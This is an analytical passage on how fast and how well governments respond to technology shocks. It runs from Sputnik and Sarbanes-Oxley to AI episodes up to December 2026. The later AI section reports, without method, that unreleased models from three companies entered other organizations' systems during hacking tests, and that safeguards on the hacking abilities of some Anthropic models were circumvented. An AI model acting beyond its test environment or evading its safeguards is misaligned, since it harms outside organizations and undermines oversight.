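Few governments go through the whole list. The US response to Three Mile Island comes closest, with a statement, an inquiry, orders, voluntary commitments and a narrow statute. President Carter promised an inquiry in an address to the nation and signed the order creating it a week later (Carter 1979, *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission on the Accident*).

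This sequence is only a tendency. Officials who already had powers issued orders about as fast as others opened inquiries, and in Japan after the Coincheck hack, regulators issued an order before they carried out an inspection. After Dolly, the request for a voluntary moratorium came on the same day as the funding ban. A new body can also be set up early if it is as small as the team DARPA started after the Morris worm. NASA was a much larger undertaking, and according to its own chronology it opened on 1 October 1958, 362 days after Sputnik's launch.

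Some common responses do not fit the sequence. Wiener's 2014 presentation for the project led by Balleisen and colleagues also lists changes of personnel, research funding, disclosure rules, higher penalties, and handing regulation to private bodies such as insurers. Carter's appointment of a new chairman for the nuclear regulator is an example of a change of personnel.

International agreements usually come last. The Option Space notes that the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with a procedure designed for speed, and that countries spent nine years negotiating the UN convention on the law of the sea. Agreements between two rivals can be quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty that followed Chernobyl after 151 days was exceptionally fast for one open to every country.

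### What a forecaster could have seen beforehand

Four features that someone could have checked before the shock, or within days of it, went with particular instruments.

The clearest sign that a government will act quickly is an existing body with power over the specific danger. Japan's financial regulator after 2016, the US nuclear regulator and Germany's nuclear authorities all issued binding orders within 40 days of a shock. It is not enough for an agency to work in the field. South Korea was already registering crypto exchanges when Terra collapsed, but the Financial Services Commission says that the money-laundering rules left it poorly equipped to act on price manipulation or protect customers' assets. No new rules bound the exchanges until the 2023 law. A forecaster has to check what the agency has the power to do, ideally before the shock, because afterward it is tempting to assume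 that an agency that acted must have had the power.

Governments tended to pass statutes faster when a draft bill or an older plan already existed. Five rows had a ready-made proposal, and three of them (Sputnik, cyberporn and Fukushima) led to a statute within a year. South Korea narrowly missed the one-year mark, and in the United States after FTX, the fraud had discredited the bill. Of the other ten rows, only Three Mile Island had a statute within a year, and that was the narrow law on testimony. If the four quick statutes had been distributed at random across the 15 rows, three or more would have been among the five with a ready-made proposal about 8% of the time. This is suggestive, but whoever fills in the "ready-made" column already knows how each case ended.

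When a foreign rival took the lead in a technology, the government responded with money and new agencies, but Sputnik is the only such case among these shocks. A rival's hostility alone does not have the same effect. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and responded with sanctions, perhaps because nobody thought the attackers had an ability America lacked.

Governments responded with prosecution or sanctions when they could identify a culprit, as in the cases of the worm, Terra, FTX, the gene-edited babies and WannaCry. None of those five led to a statute within a year. Punishing someone may relieve the pressure to write new rules, or these shocks may have exposed conduct that was already illegal, making a new law seem less urgent. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but both imply that a forecaster who sees a named suspect in the first week should raise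 the odds of an arrest and lower the odds of a quick law.

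## How often responses go too far, and what happens to them

The dates in the combined table show when governments acted, but not whether they went too far. Four tests make overreach possible to count:

1. A court struck the response down.
2. A later government repealed it, or officials left it unused.
3. It cost far more than the harm it prevented.
4. The government aimed it at the wrong target.

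Anyone can check the first two in public records. The third requires an estimate of harm that never happened, and the fourth requires agreement about what caused the shock, so careful judges will often disagree on both. In this count, a response overreaches if a substantial part of it meets any one test. Seven of the 15 responses do, or arguably do:

| Response | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
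| Cyberporn, US | Supreme Court struck down the indecency bans | clear |
| Sputnik, US | missile spending answered a Soviet lead that was mostly imaginary | clear, for that part |
| Dolly, Britain | Parliament replaced the emergency ban in 2008, and the legal gap had never existed | disputed |
| Terra, South Korea | new rules do little about the flaw that caused the collapse | disputed |
| FTX, US | regulators sued exchanges that had not failed, and later dropped the cases | disputed |
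| Three Mile Island, US | stricter rules may have raised the cost of reactors too far | disputed |
| Fukushima, Germany | courts ruled one plant's shutdown order unlawful, and the phase-out's costs are contested | disputed |

The other eight cases show no clear sign of overreach: Dolly in the United States, the worm, Mt. Gox, Coincheck, FTX in Japan, the gene-edited babies, WannaCry, and Meltdown and Spectre. In the last two cases, the government never told anyone to make computers safer, so it had little chance to go too far.

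The strict count is two in 15, which gives an estimate of 18% under the rule of succession, with a 90% range of 5% to 34%. The generous count is seven in 15, which gives 47%, with a range of 28% to 67%. The choice of judge adds about as much uncertainty to the estimate as the small number of cases does.

The disputed cases each raise a different question. Britain's emergency ban was unnecessary but did almost no harm, and cloning babies is still a crime there. South Korea's law was poorly matched to the event that prompted it, but few people would call it excessive, so anyone who counts only excessive responses as overreach would exclude it. The lawsuits against crypto exchanges ended because a new administration disagreed with them, which doesn't show that the lawsuits were wrong.

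All four responses that included a statute within a year are among the seven counted as going too far, compared with three of the other 11. Quick laws may cause overreach by leaving less time for objections, but only two of the four cases, cyberporn and Germany, could support that explanation, which is too few to show it. The quick law after Three Mile Island only helped an inquiry, and the doubtful spending after Sputnik was on missiles, not on the new space agency.

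### The dispute over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Researchers have debated overreach in most detail over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a response to accounting fraud rather than to a new technology. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a larger one in June 2002. President Bush signed the act on 30 July 2002, 240 days after Enron's filing. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and fraud, and an outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

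Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, called the law a blunder. The article concentrates on four of its requirements: fully independent audit committees on company boards, limits on the consulting work that auditors can do for their clients, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of accounts by top managers. Romano makes three main claims about them:

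- **The ideas were old.** Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and regulators had pursued it again in 1999 and 2000.
- **They had little to do with Enron.** A stalled law on campaign finance also passed after the collapse, although Enron's political donations had not caused it.
- **Evidence against them already existed.** Most published studies found that auditors who also did consulting were no worse at auditing, and that a fully independent committee was no better than one with an independent majority.

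Legislators had little time to weigh any of this. The Senate adopted the ban on loans without debate, replacing a rule that would only have required companies to disclose them. Romano recommended that Congress write an expiry date into emergency laws, so that it would have to reconsider them once the scandal had faded. In one version, the regulator would review the law after three or four years, taking account of academic research, and the law would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Romano preferred an independent committee for the review, doubting that a regulator would ever recommend giving up its own powers.

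The combined table gives this argument some support. All five responses with a ready-made proposal are on the list of possible overreach. In two of them, however, the doubtful part was not the proposal but missile spending (after Sputnik) or lawsuits (after FTX).

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and reached a more favorable, though not final, view of the act. They agreed with Romano that researchers had found little evidence that consulting harms audits, but disagreed about audit committees, because most studies associate more independent committees with better financial reporting. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the law unevenly but thought it had improved how companies were run. He suspected that the law angered academics partly because it contradicted their theories.

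Critics of the act rely mainly on its direct costs, which are the easiest to measure. In the first year of Section 404, Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on compliance. One study estimated that audit fees rose 86% for small companies just above the size at which the rule applied. For a company worth roughly $135 million, that was about $528,000, or 0.4% of its value, in one year. Stock prices of small companies also rose when regulators postponed their deadline, which suggests that investors expected the rule to cost more than it was worth to them.

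Defenders reply that first-year costs were misleading. Costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, and dropped again after the oversight board simplified its standard in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid about $350,000 on average for the attestation. Some of the early spending also went on controls that a 1977 law already required. Two other common complaints look weak, because the number of companies going public began falling before the act, and shareholder lawsuits rose until 2004 but then returned to their earlier level.

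The benefits are harder to establish. Auditors were the first to detect 24% of corporate frauds after the act, up from 6% before it. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Both changes might have happened without the act, since Enron had frightened boards and auditors. The new rules also didn't prevent auditors from approving the accounts of Bear Stearns in January 2008, less than seven weeks before the bank collapsed.

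Surveys of companies gave mixed results. In one, 80% said the auditor's attestation had improved the quality of their controls. In another, from 2008 and 2009, only 19% thought the benefits of Section 404 exceeded its costs, and a further 20% thought the two were equal. Managers probably understate the rule's overall value, because they bear the costs while much of the benefit goes to investors. Studies of how the stock market reacted as the law moved through Congress contradict one another. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that research could not establish whether the act had done more good than harm.

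Newer evidence has not settled the question. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from attestation. Among 100 companies that had to correct their accounts, 73% of the exempt ones reported ineffective controls, compared with 59% of the others. Defenders of attestation would expect that difference, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

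Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, defends crisis laws on the ground that financial reform passes after a crash or not at all. Investors are numerous and poorly organized, while the financial industry is small, rich and always present in Washington, so only a crash makes it worthwhile for a politician to organize investors. Once the crisis fades, the industry regains its influence, and enforcement weakens until Congress cuts the law back, a cycle Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but argues that later amendments usually remove them quickly.

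Romano and Coffee therefore disagree mostly about what would happen without the hasty law. Romano expects state governments and stock exchanges, which compete to attract companies, to find better rules. Coffee expects no reform. If Coffee is right, giving the law an automatic expiry date would help the industry, which would only have to block a renewal when few voters were watching.

Events since 2002 look more like Coffee's curve than a permanent blunder. Congress exempted the smallest companies from the attestation in 2010 and young ones in 2012. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed on 19 May 2026 to require it only of companies with more than $2 billion of publicly held shares. The law professor George Georgiev, who supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal, told the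 SEC that limited disclosure and no attestation would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analyzed (Georgiev 2026).

The act also gave accounting firms a reason to defend it. Umesh (2026) reported in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that the firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees threatened by the SEC's plans. The oversight board survives too. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down only a limit on removing its members. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC had approved changes to another of the board's standards in November, more than 24 years after the act.

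### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and shrinks only partly afterward. Econlib's *Government Growth* applies the idea to the two world wars and the Great Depression, and explains that some powers last because they become part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

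A ratchet can be measured by comparing three points in time. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors before a crisis, 300 at its height and 160 five years later. It has kept 60 of the extra 200, or 30%. But if the agency would have grown to 130 inspectors without the crisis, only 30 of those 60 are a result of it. Estimates of the ratchet therefore depend heavily on the assumed trend. The team set up after the Morris worm grew from five people to 250, but the internet grew far more, so little of the team's growth can be attributed to the worm.

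Higgs expects powers to remain and Coffee expects them to erode, but Sarbanes-Oxley shows that both can happen to one law. Its attestation rule, which burdens companies, has shrunk. Its oversight board, which has its own income from fees and a staff of more than 600, grew for at least a decade. A rule with organized opponents is probably much more likely to erode than an agency with employees and a budget.

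### What expiry dates did to the Patriot Act

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so it ought to directly remedy the ratchet. Congress put sunset clauses on sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, a report by Congress's research service, follows the other two, along with a third power that Congress added in 2004:

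- **Section 215** let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation.
- **Roving wiretaps** could follow a target who changed phones.
- **The "lone wolf" power** allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group or state.

Congress extended these powers at least eight times, sometimes for only weeks and once as part of a defense spending law. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed through leaks that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Two federal appeals courts held that the program was probably illegal, according to the digital rights group EFF.

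The expiry date let members of Congress who wanted new limits refuse to renew the Patriot Act powers, which lapsed on 1 June 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act restored them the next day with restrictions. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the House left Washington without passing another extension, and Congress had still not renewed them a year later. According to a Department of Justice letter to two senators, the law on business records and roving wiretaps reverted to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. The lapsed powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the expiry.

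Section 215 was meant to last about four years but lasted more than 18, and then ended almost completely. The government kept 14 of the 16 temporary powers, or 88%, which fits Higgs's argument well. But this count treats every provision as equally important, and Section 215 was by far the most controversial.

The clauses forced Congress to vote and gave critics something to bargain with in 2015, but they did not produce the calm review of evidence that Romano hoped for. Until the leaks, most people outside the government did not know how officials were using Section 215, so the public debate over the early renewals was mostly about the wording of the law. An expiry date works better if the law also requires officials to report how they have used the power.

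Expiry dates also work only if something stops when they arrive. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission with a requirement for periodic reauthorization. Its authorization ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding it and it stayed open. The education act that followed Sputnik was a four-year emergency measure, but it lasted for decades.

Sunset clauses might therefore affect different laws differently. Intelligence agencies wanted the Patriot Act's powers and were always available to argue for them, so renewal was easy for more than a decade. Under Coffee's theory, a law that protects unorganized people from an organized industry would struggle to win even its first renewal. This is only a hypothesis, because one surveillance law cannot test it.

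### An older aim and a new shock

The attacks of September 2001 also led to a response much less directly connected to them. The United States invaded Iraq, which had taken no part in the attacks, on 20 March 2003, 555 days later.

The idea of removing Saddam Hussein from power predated the September 11 attacks. In January 1998 a group called the Project for the New American Century urged President Clinton to do so. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz signed the letter and later led the Defense Department under Bush. Congress passed a law later in 1998 that made a change of government in Iraq official US policy, but hardly anyone in power proposed an invasion. As a candidate in 2000, Bush called for a "humble" foreign policy, and his advisers disagreed with one another about Iraq.

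The September 11 attacks made advisers who had long warned about hostile states seem right. They could argue that the country had already waited too long once, and that the next attack might involve a biological or nuclear weapon. They were responding to a hypothetical attack much worse than the one that had happened. Much of their evidence was secret, so legislators and journalists had to trust the administration's account of it. Congress authorized the Iraq war in October 2002, and the president signed the authorization 400 days after the attacks.

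American inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. It meets the third and fourth tests of overreach more clearly than any case in the combined table, which excludes it because the shock was not about a technology. The authorization remained law for more than two decades, long after the government it named had fallen.

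Iraq suggests a way to anticipate responses that a list of draft bills would miss. Before a shock, a forecaster can ask which groups inside a government have a large aim they cannot yet achieve, and what kind of event would seem to prove them right. The event need not be closely related to the aim. In 2001, a general fear of foreign threats, combined with sympathetic officials already in the right jobs, was enough. Many such groups exist at any time and most never get their chance, so this check is more useful for listing possible responses than for picking the likely one.

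### When governments do too little

Four tests, matching those for overreaction, can identify underreaction: an official body finds the response inadequate, the government later has to add measures it left out, the harm returns and costs far more than preventing it would have, or the response leaves the cause of the harm in place.

Inaction alone does not show that a government did too little, because sometimes nothing more was needed. Romano points out that Congress passed no major new regulation after the stock market crash of October 1987, the largest one-day fall up to then. Prices recovered within about two years, so this may have been a reasonable choice. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre are a similar case, since no large attack using them has come to light.

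Seven responses in the combined table meet at least one test, or arguably do:

| Response | What the government left undone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, US | auditors found nobody in charge of internet security, and the White House declined to act | clear |
| Mt. Gox, Japan | no binding rules for 819 days, then a gap that the Coincheck theft exposed | clear |
| Terra, South Korea | most rules on issuing stablecoins postponed | clear |
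| FTX, US | still no federal statute for crypto exchanges | clear |
| WannaCry, US | no duty to make computers more secure | clear |
| Cyberporn, US | little done about adults who used the internet to reach children | disputed |
| Dolly, US | no law against cloning people, though a commission asked for one | disputed |

Forty-six days after WannaCry, an attack known as NotPetya used the same flaw in Windows and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. No government could have written and enforced a rule in six weeks, so NotPetya is weak evidence of underreaction. Better evidence is that the US government did not require pipeline companies to report such attacks until after criminals shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast in May 2021.

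The verdict on the response to Dolly the sheep is disputed because nobody is known to have cloned a person. Economists who opposed licensing exchanges would also not count FTX as a clear case.

Governments did too little five times and too much twice by the strict count, and made each error seven times by the generous count. Even the strict count is not strong evidence that doing too little is more common. If the two errors were equally likely, seven cases would split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45% of the time.

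The table probably undercounts underreaction for two reasons. It includes too few shocks that led to no response, and overreach leaves better records, such as court rulings that strike down laws, than a failure to legislate does. Underreaction is therefore probably the more common error, perhaps by a wide margin. Hindsight creates a bias in the other direction, since any harm that returns can make the earlier response look too weak, even if no practical rule would have stopped it.

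How often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Most of the overreach in the table cost little or ended quickly, and courts blocked the online indecency law before anyone enforced it. The Iraq War cost more than all of it combined, except perhaps the missile spending after Sputnik. A forecaster who expects a weak response to most shocks should still leave some probability for a very large response aimed at something other than the source of the shock.

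The same response can both overreach and underreact. Three of the seven responses in the underreaction table (cyberporn, Terra and FTX in the United States) also appear in the overreach table, partly because a law aimed at the wrong target usually doesn't address the right one.

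## AI shocks since 2022 as a test of the base rates

FTX, the most recent shock in the combined table, collapsed 22 days before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The AI episodes since then are new cases, and the historical rates, if reliable, should roughly predict what governments did. Whoever picks the episodes already knows how they turned out, so the test is not blind. As before, days are counted from when the public learned of each shock, and observation ends on 5 December 2026.

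### ChatGPT: a slow start

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Dolly, it was a demonstration, but most people who tried it were more amused than alarmed. Clinton wrote to his bioethics commission two days after the news of Dolly, but a House subcommittee did not hold a hearing on the new AI systems until 8 March 2023, 98 days after ChatGPT's release.

Italy issued the first binding order on 30 March, day 120, when its data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for collecting the data and no way to keep young children out. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then added privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check, and returned on 28 April. The authority needed no new law because the EU's privacy regulation already gave it the power to act. Italy's response time was 10 days if measured from the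 leak that preceded the order, in which a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

China's regulators published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT came out, and issued the final version on 10 July, day 222. Companies that offer such services to the public must keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The regulators had a head start, since they had adopted rules on AI-generated media five days before ChatGPT's release.

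The European Union was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT was released. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. By December 2022, the member states had added a short section on these models. Parliament then asked for much more extensive rules, while France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on the makers of large models.

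Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, day 373. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess the risks and report serious incidents. The act became law on 13 June 2024, day 561, and those duties applied from August 2025. As with Mt. Gox in Japan, the shock probably did more to change the law's content than to bring it about.

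In the United States, seven AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In October, 334 days after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has passed no law regulating such models.

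### DeepSeek: a rival without a Sputnik response

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later, on 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors feared that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models at a much lower cost.

The US government responded to Sputnik with money and new agencies, but no new agency or large appropriation followed DeepSeek. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had announced the largest spending plan of January 2025 six days before the shock. It was a private venture called Stargate that aimed to put $500 billion into data centers. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 mostly proposed to help companies by removing regulations.

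Governments banned the app instead, usually on their own devices. Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek on 28 January and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. NASA blocked it on 31 January, and Australia removed it from government devices on 4 February. The bans addressed user data flowing to China, which was not what had frightened investors. Congress had already banned TikTok on federal devices in 2022, which gave it a model to copy, and in December 2025, on day 325, a defense law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's software.

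The Sputnik prediction may have failed because the US government paid for nearly all American rocketry in 1957, while private companies were already spending heavily on AI in 2025. The prediction also rested on a single case.

### Grok: victims, a culprit and laws already on the books

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Many of the images appeared publicly. Unlike the ChatGPT and DeepSeek shocks, this one had identifiable victims from the start, and much of the conduct was already illegal.

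Governments acted quickly. India ordered X to fix the problem on 2 January, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission did so two weeks later. X restricted the image tool, and both blocks ended by early February.

In June 2025 Britain's Parliament made it a crime to create such images of adults without consent, but ministers did not bring the offense into force until 6 February, about 36 days after the scandal began. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill on 13 January that would let victims sue, and sent it to the House.

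### An order that came before the shock

In June 2026 the US government issued a binding order over a danger the public had not yet heard about. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to show new models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's order reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

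Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI. OpenAI also limited its newest model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Commerce dropped the license requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

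The public learned of the flaw and the order at the same time, so the measured response time is zero days. That number is meaningless because officials had a private warning, so the rates below exclude this case.

The episode also weakens the advice to read the statutes for what an agency can do. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department's published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. A careful forecaster would have concluded that Commerce probably lacked the power, but Commerce acted anyway. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

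### The test incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). By 10 September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

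These were malfunctions, and the closest precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, which also went further than its maker intended. Defense officials held a review of the worm within six days and founded a response team within 12 days. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in 2026, the FBI declined to comment (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

The first formal step came on 4 August, day 14, when officials discussed a framework for testing new models with representatives of more than ten AI companies at the White House. According to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the framework gives the government and selected partners up to 30 days of access to a model before release and excludes models whose weights anyone can download. The order of 2 June had already set a deadline of 1 August for this framework,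 so the meeting would probably have taken place without the incidents. On 10 September the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The step that clearly came after the disclosures, and referred to the same problem, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September, day 70. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

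1. Controls inside each company to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

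On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls by the end of the year. They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls, and the companies will aim to hold their board reviews by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, published on 6 December, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

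### How far the disclosures caused the accord

The accord's wording is the best evidence that the disclosures mattered. Companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects this promise to the incidents that three of the six signers had reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, which again mentions models that enter systems "in unexpected ways".

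The voluntary approach, however, predates the incidents. The June order relied on cooperation rather than licensing, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which were unrelated to the break-ins.

Several other pressures built up over the same ten weeks. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Researchers resigned over safety, and industry leaders asked for stronger oversight (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026)). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. Senators were drafting a bill, and the midterm elections were five weeks away when Trump signed.

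These pressures were linked to the disclosures. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the calls for a slowdown came after several more disclosures. A reasonable reading is that the incidents largely explain the accord's timing and one of its promises, while the administration's earlier preference for self-regulation explains its form. Without the incidents, the government would still have had a voluntary testing framework in August, but it might not have held a signing ceremony.

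Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, defended this approach to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, saying that fixed rules would soon be out of date and could have unintended consequences. Kupor and others also believe that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, so a company could not lightly ignore them. That could give the promises some legal weight, although nobody has tested this.

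The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse to cooperate once the White House decides its model threatens national security. Anthropic's experience in June supports her view.

### Congress and the objection on 29 September

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The draft most likely to pass was a bipartisan Senate bill, and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it within a week. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026),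 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The talks soon ran into trouble over how far the bill should go. By 29 September they had stalled, according to the two senators leading them, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill rose and stalled within 19 days.

On the same day, Cruz blocked another safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The Democrat Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Cruz did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The account comes from Warner's office, but there is little reason to doubt it. A single objection doesn't show how a full vote would have gone. In January, the Senate had passed the bill on sexualized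 images by unanimous consent.

On 4 December the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): it sets no binding federal safety standards.
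- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft with one Republican backer): government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

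### Waymo and the value of a permit

California dealt with a smaller problem much more firmly. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

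The state had done something similar in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival company, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Both companies needed the state's permission to operate, so officials could withdraw or narrow it without the legislature's approval.

Waymo lost access to every freeway in the state, although its cars had hurt nobody. Models from three AI companies went beyond their test environments, in several cases into other organizations' systems, and 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, no federal rule appears to require companies to prevent this. The two governments differ in other ways, but the size of the harm clearly does not explain why they responded differently.

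### Scoring the rates

The table uses the same columns for the AI cases as for the older shocks. The Grok figures start from 1 January 2026 and could be off by a day or two.

| Shock and government | First official act | First binding measure | Statute | Main instruments | Ready-made proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 120 | 120 | none, existing law applied | order | not needed |
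| ChatGPT, China | 132 | 222 | 1,466+ | rules for providers | partly |
| ChatGPT, EU | unclear | 561 | 561 | additions to a pending law | yes |
| ChatGPT, US | 98 | 334 | 1,466+ | voluntary commitments, order | no |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 1 | 3 | none, existing law applied | order | not needed |
| DeepSeek, Australia | 8 | 8 | none, existing rules applied | device ban | not needed |
| DeepSeek, US | 4 | 4 | 325 (narrow) | device bans | partly |
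| Grok, Indonesia | 9 | 9 | none, existing law applied | temporary block | not needed |
| Grok, Britain | 11 | 36 | none, existing law applied | inquiry, new offense in force | yes |
| Test incidents, US | 14 (70 if only the accord counts) | 137+ | 137+ | voluntary accord | yes |
| Waymo, California | unclear | unclear | none, existing powers applied | freeway ban | not needed |

The table includes Italy, Australia and Indonesia because they acted, but omits dozens of governments that did nothing. The American rows are the fairest test because any such table would include the United States, whatever it had done.

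| What the older shocks predicted | What happened with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First official act within a month (11 of 13) | 6 of 9, and all three exceptions followed ChatGPT | partly right |
| Binding measure within 40 days (7 of 15) | 5 of 10 | right |
| Later binding measures are statutes, from day 227 on | an Italian order on day 120, Chinese rules on day 222, a US order on day 334 | wrong |
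| Statute within a year (29%) | 1 of 7, and that one narrow | consistent |
| A rival's lead brings money and new agencies | device bans | wrong |
| A known culprit brings prosecutors and no quick law | inquiries into X, but an accord with the companies behind the test incidents | mixed |
| Clear overreach in 18% of cases, or 47% with disputed ones | none clear, two disputed | too early |

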